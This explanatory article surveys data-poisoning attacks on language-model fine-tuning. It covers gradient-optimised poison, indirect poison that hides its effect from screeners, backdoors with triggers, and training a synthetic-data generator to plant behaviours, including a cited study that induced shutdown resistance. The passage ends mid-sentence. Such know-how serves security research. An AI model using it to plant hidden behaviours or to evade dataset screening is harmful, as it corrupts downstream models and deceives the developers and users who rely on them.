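# Poisoning fine-tuning data with synthetic examples optimised by gradients

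## How fine-tuning data are made and how they can be poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that training gives the model a property the attacker chose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

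Attackers can poison large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in several ways. One is through supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example texts or on prompts paired with good responses. Much of this data is now synthetic, meaning written by another language model. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) presented Dataset Policy Gradient, a method for training the model that writes the data (the generator) so that a model fine-tuned on its output scores well on a chosen measure. They also warned, in one paragraph, that adversaries could use this kind of control to plant biases or behaviours.

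### One step of fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes the usual order of training. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model to predict the next token across a vast amount of unstructured text. They then train it on a far smaller set of instructions and responses to make it useful for answering people's questions.

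Suppose the fine-tuning set holds $N$ pairs, each a prompt $x_i$ with a response $y_i$, and write $\theta$ for the weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ that the model gives to each response. In practice the developer minimises a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token adds its own penalty. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 1 it is zero.

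The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes this step using the gradient computed on a small random batch of examples. Adam, the more common optimiser for language models, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a run with a variant of Adam that made three passes through 9,625 examples in batches of 32, which comes to about 900 steps.

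*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) writes the gradient update used in training with the dataset split into clean and poisoned examples. The gradient is an average over all the examples, so each poisoned example pulls the weights in its own direction, and the formula treats it the same as a clean one. The attack depends on this effect on the weights, and the meaning of the text matters only to a person or filter that reads it.

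### From the generator to the developer

A synthetic dataset often starts from text that somebody else wrote. *Learning to Learn from Context* started from 3,515 documents. GLM-5.2 wrote questions about them, and a much larger teacher model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, wrote the answers. A smaller Qwen model, the student, was then trained on the result. *FineInstructions* produces billions of question-answer pairs by taking about 18 million templates, drawn from real user queries, and filling them with material from pre-training documents.

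An attacker can already poison the data at this stage through the source material, because a teacher model that reads outside text while it works may encounter instructions planted to steer it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step. The researchers planted text in the environment where a teacher was recording its work. The teacher followed it, and the recordings of its bad behaviour went into the student's training set. With 2.3–5% of the data affected, the attack succeeded almost every time. The student also did better at its ordinary tasks than a model trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only that performance would not have noticed the attack.

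A generator corrupted by standard poisoning methods passes on little poison when it answers ordinary queries. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found poison in fewer than 0.1% of the responses from such models. This is because a model poisoned on one topic misbehaves on that topic, and at most 0.24% of queries in the collections they examined touched the topic in question. Liang and colleagues then designed a poison that attaches itself to ordinary responses, and it did spread to downstream models. The dilution also depends on someone other than the attacker choosing the queries. An attacker who runs the generator, picks the prompts and publishes the output avoids it, and anyone using Dataset Policy Gradient for harm would be in this position.

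Publishing a poisoned dataset is probably the easiest way to get poisoned examples into a developer's fine-tuning data. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) count over 100,000 datasets on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and data. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) list popular collections of worked reasoning there, of which OpenThoughts-114k is downloaded the most, at 76,000 times a month. They also found that models trained on their poisoned collections improved by 10–15% on three standard reasoning benchmarks. A developer choosing between datasets by benchmark score could well choose the poisoned one.

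Developers also buy data or get it from contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of tampering with the public web. Attackers can also change what a developer downloads. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A publisher can guard against this by posting a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data that the downloader recomputes and compares with the posted one. This check catches substitutions made after publication, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

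### Goals and access

Some attackers want the trained model to have a constant bias, which appears whenever a particular subject or task comes up. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to shift a model's leaning, including on matters outside the training examples. Other attackers want a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a particular phrase followed them. Backdoors appeal to attackers because ordinary tests never include the trigger, so the model appears normal.

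An attacker may also want to reduce the model's quality in general, which NIST classifies as an availability attack. This looks like the least promising goal in fine-tuning, because a developer who sees scores collapse can discard the dataset.

NIST separates what an attacker controls from what the attacker knows. Someone who can rewrite the victim's weights does not need poisoned data, because they can plant the behaviour directly. A data poisoner who only has a copy of the weights can use it to compute gradients, and so estimate what a given example would do in training. Many victims start from a model whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker can get this knowledge without a breach.

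A fine-tuning API gives an attacker less access. The provider trains its own model on a file the customer uploads and keeps the weights private. An attacker can pay for a trial run and query the resulting model, but cannot see gradients. Souly and colleagues ran some of their backdoor experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API.

The weakest attacker can only publish data. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) defines this attacker as one who inserts a few examples but has no control over the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the examples. Experiments tend to overstate what such an attacker could do because, as Fendley and colleagues observe, many papers assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the poison against it beforehand. Someone who only uploads a dataset would have to guess the learning rate,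 the number of passes and whatever other data the developer mixes in.

### Measuring an attack

Papers on data poisoning often use two measures. The poisoned fraction is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour.

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, so about 1% of the data was poisoned. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model include a certain kind of content, such as a year or a place name, in the poems it wrote. Each model was tested on 500 prompts. In the worst case, the content appeared in 91.5% of Qwen-3-8B's outputs. On unrelated tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of answers, averaged over all models and settings.

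The 91.5% figure is the best result of many attempts. The average success rate across twelve models and sixteen versions of the poison was 38.8%, although the rate exceeded 70% for eleven of the twelve models in their most vulnerable setting. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can test versions before publishing.

The poisoned fraction can make an attack look harder than it is. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with varying amounts of clean and poisoned data and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, though it cut the poisoned fraction a hundredfold. In pre-training, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and for the largest model that was 0.00016% of the training text. All these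 attacks were backdoors. Dilution may have had little effect partly because clean data seldom contain the trigger and so seldom overwrite what the model has learned about it. Clean examples can contradict a constant bias, so dilution might weaken that kind of attack more.

### Poison that does not look like its effect

The poems are a direct poison, meaning that the training examples show the unwanted behaviour and the model imitates it. A reviewer who knew what to look for could find the behaviour with a text search. An indirect poison induces a behaviour that the examples do not show. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in pre-training by making models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although the pair appeared nowhere in the training text.

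In an intermediate case, Chaudhari and colleagues altered only the reasoning steps in their examples. They left the questions and the correct final answers unchanged, so checking the answers would not have flagged any of the examples. Tampered reasoning about organic chemistry could bias a model's recommendations about online privacy, a subject missing from the training set. The success rate on such unseen tasks exceeded 70%.

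Indirect poison is harder to screen for because the reviewer has to predict what training will do, rather than just recognise bad content. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how hard this is in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They assembled 6,575 small fine-tuning sets, selected to read like ordinary training data while producing one of eight behaviours, including resistance to being shut down. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 sets predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86% on the same sets.

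So these effects are hard but not impossible for people to spot, and the model's score gives some reason for optimism about automated screening. But the test was generous, since guessing earns 50%, and a developer with a new dataset has no short list of suspects and may not suspect anything. The attack's results also need some discounting. Ye and colleagues counted a set if the behaviour rose clearly above its usual rate and appeared in at least three test responses, a bar low enough that an effect can be real but of little use to anyone. They also fine-tuned on each set of about 150 examples alone, without mixing it into a larger body of clean data.

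Some of the known ways to produce indirect effects were found by accident or through laborious hand construction. The best known of these is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that do not visibly express it. A person writing poison by hand has to guess which text will cause which behaviour. The safest guess is to write out the behaviour itself, but that is also the easiest to catch. Language models can polish the text. Sun and colleagues had one model write each poisoned example and another grade how naturally the planted content fitted in, but the grade did not measure how the example would affect a model trained on it.

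Optimisation by gradients scores a candidate example by its calculated effect on the trained model and searches for examples that score well, whether or not a reader could see why they have that effect. Thrush and colleagues used it to produce passages that looked like normal rewordings of Wikipedia articles but changed a model's weights in a chosen pattern. The pattern was not itself a harmful behaviour. Ye and colleagues have since used Dataset Policy Gradient as one of four ways of finding datasets for a test collection on predicting side effects. They were not attacking a defended system. It is still unsettled whether poison computed in this way is stronger or harder to detect than poison written by hand, and whether an attacker who lacks the victim's exact weights and training settings can compute it at all.

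## Earlier methods that optimise poisoned examples with gradients

To compute poison instead of guessing at it, an attacker has to solve one optimisation problem with another inside it. The developer's training run finds weights that fit the data, and the attacker looks for data that will make those weights serve the attacker's goal. Write $C$ for the clean examples, $P$ for the poison set and $\Phi$ for the target metric, a number computed from the trained model that rises as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

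$$\max_{P}\ \Phi\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, C \cup P)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training on the mixed data. Researchers call a nested problem of this kind bilevel, or two-level.

The same formula covers very different attacks, depending on $\Phi$. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the trained model's loss on held-out data as $\Phi$, so the best poison set does the most general damage. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues wanted an image classifier to mislabel one particular photograph, so their metric depended only on that photograph.

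### Differentiating through training

If an example is made of numbers that can vary smoothly, like the brightness of pixels, the attacker can compute the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to the poison and nudge the poison uphill. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dP} = \nabla\Phi(\theta_T)^\top\, \frac{d\theta_T}{dP}$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the weights after the last of $T$ training steps. The first factor is cheap, because it depends only on the finished model. The second is expensive. The poison affected many steps of the run, and each step began from weights that earlier poison had already shifted. For plain gradient descent,

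$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dP} = \big(I - \eta\, \nabla^2 L(\theta_t)\big)\frac{d\theta_t}{dP} \;-\; \eta\, \frac{\partial\, \nabla L(\theta_t)}{\partial P}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L$ is the Hessian, a table of how each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. The first term carries forward the effect of the poison in earlier steps, and the second adds its effect in the current step.

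To work backwards through this chain, a computer must store the weights from every step or recompute them. One copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing a copy for each step of a 900-step fine-tuning run would take more than 14 terabytes. The attacker would also have to repeat the calculation each time the poison changed.

Early attackers avoided the problem by choosing simple victims. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, recounts that the first two-level attacks worked only on models whose training problem has an exact solution. In 2017 researchers tried neural networks by following between 60 and 200 steps of training. According to Huang and colleagues, this failed on deep networks, and the 2017 team concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other kinds of model. That conclusion did not last, because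 cheaper approximations turned out to work better. (Dataset Policy Gradient does compute an exact derivative through training, a metagradient, but with respect to the weight of each example and not its content.)

### Unrolling a few steps

Huang and colleagues simulated just two steps of the victim's training and differentiated through those:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_0;\, C \cup P)$$
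$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_1;\, C \cup P)$$
$$P \leftarrow P + \gamma\, \nabla_P\, \Phi(\theta_2)$$

The last line moves the poison a step of size $\gamma$ in the direction that would most improve the attacker's metric two steps later. This is called unrolling.

The paper gives two reasons for using only two steps to approximate the gradient through a training run of thousands. First, under mild conditions the approximation error shrinks exponentially as steps are added, so the first few capture most of the gradient, while rounding errors build up with every further step. Second, an attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the batches, so an exact gradient for one simulated run would produce poison tailored to a run that never happens. The attack therefore averages the calculation over 24 stand-in models, each at a different stage of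 training.

The attack worked on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. When the victim fine-tuned a model whose weights the attacker knew, about 25 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate. When the victim trained from random weights, poisoning 1% of the images gave success rates of 40–90%, even though every poisoned image kept its correct label and looked nearly normal. Fine-tuning a language model from public weights resembles the first case, which is easier for the attacker.

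*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* applied the same idea to text in 2020, with a single unrolled step.

### Gradient matching

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) dropped the simulated steps. They kept one trained model fixed and compared two gradients on it. The first belongs to the attacker's loss, $L_{\text{adv}} = -\Phi$, which falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. The second is the ordinary training gradient of the poison set. The attacker edits the poison to maximise the cosine of the angle between them:

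$$\cos = \frac{\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L(\theta;\, P)}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \rVert\; \lVert \nabla L(\theta;\, P) \rVert}$$

This helps because, when the victim takes one small training step on the poison, the attacker's loss changes by about $-\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{adv}} \cdot \nabla L(\theta; P)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the change is negative, so the victim lowers the attacker's loss by training as usual. If their cosine is zero, the step has almost no effect on the attacker's loss. The cosine formula ignores the lengths of the gradients because they vary enormously over a training run.

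This argument needs the gradients to stay aligned at nearly every step, but the attacker aligns them at only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues proved that alignment throughout training is enough if the steps are suitably small, but they could only check by experiment whether the gradients stay aligned. In the poisoned image classifier they examined, the average alignment stayed positive for the whole run, whereas training moved the clean one further from the attacker's goal in most epochs.

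Gradient matching also takes much less compute, because each calculation involves only the poison set and one model. The team poisoned ImageNet, a collection of over a million images, in under four GPU-hours, and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days. With 0.05% of the images altered, a newly trained classifier mislabelled the chosen image 80% of the time.

An attacker did not need to know everything about the victim's training, but a wrong guess about one routine setting could still spoil the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time when the victim used the images as they were, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly cropped and flipped them. The success rate recovered to about 91% when the attacker allowed for the cropping while making the poison.

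Average success rates also obscure wide variation between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 aeroplane photographs misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was about 79%, but around 59% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials. Images that a clean model classified confidently throughout training were the hardest to poison.

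### Influence functions

An influence function starts from the finished model and estimates how it would differ if one training example $z$ had counted slightly more. Its effect on the target metric is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) \approx -\,\nabla\Phi(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

where $\ell(z, \theta^*)$ is the loss on that example and $H$ is the Hessian of the whole training loss. It is easiest to read from right to left. The example's gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the weights (with the sign reversed). The inverse Hessian converts this pull into an actual change, allowing for the resistance of all the other data. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place and the change is small. Where it is nearly flat, the same pull moves them further. The goal gradient then converts the change in weights into a change in $\Phi$.

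Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be the dot product from gradient matching. The two methods differ mainly in whether they account for how the rest of the data counteracts a poisoned example's effect on the model.

That correction is hard to compute because the Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with smaller matrices, layer by layer. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that the change is tiny, which are not quite true of a large neural network. Because it scores examples one at a time, it can miss how they act as a group.

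To turn influence into an attack, Rosser and colleagues estimated the effect of editing an existing example by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\Delta\Phi \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla\Phi(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1} \big[\nabla_z \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta^*)\big]\, \delta$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bracketed term describes how the example's gradient changes with its content. The attacker picks the most influential examples, edits each in the direction that raises $\Phi$ fastest, and keeps the edits within a size limit.

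The researchers edited 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and repeated only the last of a small classifier's ten passes through the data. Across 2,000 combinations of test image and target class, the share that the model put in the attacker's class rose from 10% to 37%. The edits worked better than random noise of the same size or inserting one copy of the test image with the wrong label. In some runs they worked about as well as inserting 100 such copies. Poison made for one type of network had a weak and inconsistent effect on another. The test was also fairly easy, because the edits only had to work over one pass of training, and their effect faded when the researchers retrained for longer.

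### From pixels to tokens

All three approximations produce a gradient, which gives a direction for a small change. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only keep a token or replace it with another, and the gradient gives just a rough estimate of a replacement's effect. Trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens allows around $10^{1200}$ texts of 256 tokens.

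One way around this is to optimise probabilities. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues gave each position in a poisoned text its own probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. A language model normally converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can process. They fed the model a mixture of embeddings instead, weighted by these probabilities, because a mixture can vary smoothly. They then adjusted the probabilities by gradient matching, so that the poisoned text would produce a gradient close to the one from training directly on the secret prompt and response. At the end they drew tokens from the distributions with Gumbel-Softmax, which keeps the random draw differentiable during the optimisation.

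The poisoned examples were meant to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use of their data. The owner poisons the data before publishing it, then gives a suspect model the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the right response are among the model's most likely predictions. In one test, a model with 1.4 billion weights was trained from scratch with less than 0.005% of its tokens poisoned. A model not trained on the poisoned data would match its count with a probability of about $10^{-55}$.

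This number is strong evidence that the model learned something from the poison. It is not comparable to an attack success rate, because a response token can be among the model's twenty most likely predictions without being the one it writes. Putting the secret directly into the training data still worked better. The indirect poison also worked on models of other sizes, and poison made with a larger model was more effective on a small model than poison made with a model of the same small size. The attacker needed the victim's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and the experiments did not test whether the poison would work with a different one.

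The poisoned texts are gibberish because the cosine does not reward grammar or meaning. A standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality, and a developer would probably notice them in a dataset of prompts and responses.

Rosser and colleagues tried to stay closer to natural text by editing existing documents. They trained a language model with 8 million weights on about two million children's stories, then tried to make it favour one animal word where it would normally write another. Each position in a document started with all its probability on the original token. The optimisation spread that probability over alternatives, and the researchers then took the most likely token at each position. This changed about 19 tokens per document, or 10% of the text. They edited 100 documents this way and retrained the model for its last 1,000 steps.

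The probabilities moved in the intended direction in most of the 90 word pairs, and the chosen animal gained more than the others. But the edits changed the ranking of the words at only 0.1% of positions on average, so the model would nearly always have written the same thing. In a related experiment on a toy cipher, the attack had trouble changing answers the model was already confident about and was better at strengthening its existing tendencies. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise describes Infusion's behaviour changes as reliable only for images, and cites other studies in which influence estimates were weak predictors of the effects of removing or reweighting a language model's training data.

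One attack on text worked well and the other barely worked, probably more because their goals differed than because of the choice between gradient matching and influence functions. Bouaziz and colleagues taught the model a random response to a random prompt, on which the clean data had no bearing. They also wrote whole texts from scratch and repeated them in the data. Rosser and colleagues had to overturn something the model had learned from many ordinary sentences, while leaving most of each document intact. An attacker who wants to bias a chatbot on a common subject, using text that a person might read, faces a problem more like that of Rosser and colleagues.

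Both experiments used models far smaller than those behind current chatbots. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) has since used gradients to guide edits to fine-tuning data for chat models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

### Gradient matching in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning suits gradient matching better than training from scratch does, because the weights start from a known point and do not move far. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, put this into a formula. Suppose the synthetic examples match a desired gradient to within an error $\epsilon$ at the starting weights, and fine-tuning never moves the weights further than a distance $\delta$. Then at every step $t$,

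$$\lVert \nabla L_{\text{real}}(\theta_t) - \nabla L_{\text{syn}}(\theta_t) \rVert \le 2\beta\delta + \epsilon$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly either gradient can change as the weights move. A short, gentle fine-tuning run keeps $\delta$ small, so a match at the start remains a fair match at the end. The bound is less helpful to an attacker who has to guess the starting weights, or whose examples make up only a small part of the data.

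In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used gradient matching to attack the fine-tuning of world models, which predict the results of possible actions so that, for example, a robot can plan its movements. They split the two-level problem into two steps. They first searched for weights that would lead to bad plans while still predicting fairly accurately, then altered training examples so that their gradient pointed from the victim's current weights towards the harmful ones. This avoids differentiating through the fine-tuning run, but the attacker may pick harmful weights that small changes to the data cannot produce.

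The attacker could alter 10% of 5,000 recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Across twelve simulated control tasks, the agent's average reward fell by between 4% and 25%. The largest loss was for a simulated running dog, whose score dropped from 637 to 478. Installing the harmful weights directly cut the score to 270, so the poisoned data did less than half of the intended damage. On two of the twelve tasks, random changes to the data did more harm than the optimised ones. Hu and colleagues chose settings that favoured stealth, and looser settings did more damage. Even so, these are modest results for an attacker who knew the victim's exact starting weights. The recorded states are lists of continuous numbers, so the attack did not have to handle tokens.

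Nguyen and colleagues used gradient matching for a harmless purpose. They wanted a small set of synthetic examples that would train a model as well as real data, without revealing any of the real examples. They therefore matched the gradient of real movie reviews and social media posts, labelled by sentiment or emotion. Their method repeatedly adjusts the embeddings freely to improve the match, then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. To keep the text readable, each replacement must be one of the 200 tokens that a language model assigns the highest probability at that point in the sentence.

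This last restriction improved the result, even though it rules out most of the tokens that could fit the gradient. On movie reviews, a model trained on the readable text reached 90% accuracy, compared with 81% for one trained on text generated with any token allowed, which consisted of strings of unrelated words. The synthetic reviews also transferred between models. Twenty of them, generated by matching gradients in Microsoft's Phi model, raised the accuracy of a small Llama model on the same task from 69% to 89%, about the same as twenty randomly chosen real reviews. Generating a set took about two hours on one high-end GPU, using only the gradient of the model's last layer.

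The mathematics does not require the gradient to be benign, so an attacker could substitute the gradient of a planted behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues show that readable text can match a gradient closely enough to be useful. However, their synthetic film reviews openly express the sentiment they teach. To hide a behaviour, the attacker would need text about one thing whose gradient matches that of another, and restricting the text to likely words could make such a match much harder to find.

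## How Dataset Policy Gradient trains a generator of synthetic data

Gradient matching and influence functions are hard to apply to text because a token can't be changed slightly. Dataset Policy Gradient avoids this problem by optimising the generator instead of the text. The generator's weights are continuous, and a small change in them makes some texts slightly more likely and others slightly less. The generator can also write readable prose from the start, so the method does not have to teach it to. Thrush and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights and prompted it to rephrase Wikipedia articles. The prompt never mentioned the target metric, so the metric could affect the generator only through the rewards used in training.

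### One reward for a whole dataset

Write $\psi$ for the generator's weights and $\pi_\psi(x)$ for the probability that it writes the text $x$. Let $D$ be a dataset of texts from the generator, and let $A(D)$ be the target model's weights after a training run on $D$. The aim is to maximise

$$F(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_\psi}\big[\Phi(A(D))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the datasets that the generator might produce. This is the same two-level problem as in earlier attacks, except that the attacker now searches over generators and not over individual poison sets.

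Reinforcement learning offers a direct way to do this. A model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The gradient of the objective is

$$\nabla_\psi F = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_\psi}\Big[\Phi(A(D)) \sum_{x \in D} \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(x)\Big]$$

One could estimate it by having the generator write a dataset, training a target model on that dataset, measuring $\Phi$, and then raising the probability of every text in the dataset in proportion to the result. This would not require differentiating through the training run.

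The problem is that an entire training run yields only one number, even though each dataset in the largest experiment by Thrush and colleagues held 98,304 texts. A text that pushed the target model the right way would get the same credit as one that pushed it the wrong way, and telling them apart would require comparing many datasets. If the texts had independent effects of similar size, the effect of any one would be about 300 times smaller than the random variation from all the others. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this approach could take thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model. They judged it intractable for their own tasks, although an earlier method called SEAL does reward a model for its training data according to how well the retrained model performs.

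### A reward for each example

Dataset Policy Gradient attaches a weight $w_i$ to the loss of each example, so that the target model trains on $w_i\,\ell(x_i, \theta)$. Every $w_i$ equals 1, which makes this identical to ordinary fine-tuning. The weights are there only so that a computer can differentiate with respect to them. The reward for an example is its metagradient:

$$r_i = \left.\frac{\partial\, \Phi(A(w, D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

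A positive reward means $\Phi$ would have ended up higher if the example had counted slightly more. One training run gives a separate reward for every example.

The full loop works as follows, with numbers from the largest experiment:

1. The generator reads 24,576 Wikipedia articles and writes four rephrasings of each, up to 128 tokens long.
2. A fresh copy of the target model, here the small 2019 model GPT-2, trains on all 98,304 rephrasings in 96 steps of 1,024 texts.
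3. The computer measures $\Phi$ on the trained model.
4. It then works backwards through the 96 steps to find the metagradient for each rephrasing.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the generator.
6. The computer discards the trained target model, and the next round starts again from GPT-2's original weights.

Thrush and colleagues ran this loop 200 times, producing nearly 20 million rephrasings. Resetting the target model in the last step keeps the rewards relevant to the eventual user, who will also start from the original weights. Without the reset, the generator would adapt to a target model that had already trained on its earlier output.

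The four rephrasings of an article can all go into one training run, as above, or into four separate runs with one rephrasing each. Thrush and colleagues mostly used a single run because it was faster and made little difference to the results. Once the generator is trained, its user needs neither the target model nor the metagradients. The generator writes a dataset, and anyone can fine-tune on it in the usual way.

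### GRPO

The update in step 5 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning works better when it compares each reward with the reward one would have expected. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict that expected reward. GRPO saves this expense by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and using their average. It gives each answer an advantage:

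$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers in that group. Training then moves the generator's weights in the direction

$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i \sum_t \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(x_{i,t} \mid x_{i,<t})$$

apart from a constant that depends on how the software averages over tokens. Every token in a text shares that text's advantage. Tokens in a better-than-average text become more likely, and tokens in a worse-than-average one become less likely.

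In Dataset Policy Gradient, a group consists of the four rephrasings of one article. Some articles may raise the target metric however the generator words them, so comparing rephrasings within a group isolates the effect of the wording. But GRPO then doesn't account for how good the group is overall. If all four rephrasings lower the metric, the one that lowers it least still gets a positive advantage.

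Not all versions of the algorithm divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide. The division probably helps here, because one text among thousands has only a tiny effect on the target model, so the raw metagradients can be very small. Dividing removes their scale, so a group whose rewards differ only slightly can move the generator as much as one whose rewards differ widely. However, verl, the software library that Thrush and colleagues used to train the generator, adds one millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a group with a spread far below that has little influence.

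GRPO also limits how much the generator can change. Once an update has raised the probability of a well-rewarded token beyond a set ratio, that token no longer contributes to further updates on the same batch. The default limit is 20%, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* (2025). A separate term can penalise the generator for drifting from the original model. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a coefficient of 0.04, but Thrush and colleagues set it to zero, so their training objective favoured readable text and faithful rephrasing only when they scored well.

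### A worked example

Suppose the target model has just two weights, $a$ and $b$, and trains for a single SGD step with a learning rate of 0.1. The target metric is the value of $a$ after the step. The generator has written three rephrasings of one article, and their loss gradients are $(-2, 0)$, $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$. With example weights included, the step changes $a$ to

$$a - 0.1\,(-2w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = a + 0.2\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 - 0.1\,w_3$$

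The reward for each rephrasing is the derivative with respect to its weight, which is the number multiplying that weight. The rewards have a mean of about 0.067 and a standard deviation of about 0.125, which gives the advantages below.

| Rephrasing | Gradient | Reward | Advantage | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 0.2 | 1.07 | 36.9% |
| B | (−1, 3) | 0.1 | 0.27 | 34.1% |
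| C | (1, 1) | −0.1 | −1.34 | 29.0% |

Rephrasing B has the largest gradient, so it moves the target model furthest, but it mostly changes $b$, which doesn't affect the metric. Rephrasing C lowers $a$, so it gets a negative reward.

The last column treats the generator as if it could write only these three texts and began with equal probabilities. It gives each text a score, converts the scores to probabilities in the way language models do, and lets the update add a tenth of the advantage to each score. The average reward then rises from 0.067 to 0.079. (The advantages above use the population standard deviation. verl uses the sample version, which gives 0.87, 0.22 and −1.09, in the same proportions.)

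A real generator rarely writes the same text twice. But all its outputs depend on the same weights, so if a phrase receives high rewards in one article, the update makes similar phrasing more likely in others. The generator can therefore produce effective rephrasings of articles it wasn't trained on.

### From one step to many

The worked example is a case of a general formula. If the target model takes one SGD step from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, the reward for an example is

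$$r_i = -\eta\, \nabla\Phi(\theta_1) \cdot \nabla \ell(x_i, \theta_0)$$

This is the dot product from gradient matching. With a single SGD step, Dataset Policy Gradient therefore scores examples much as the earlier methods did, but it is new in using those scores to train a generator.

Longer training runs add something. If the model uses example $x_i$ at step $t$ of $T$, its reward is

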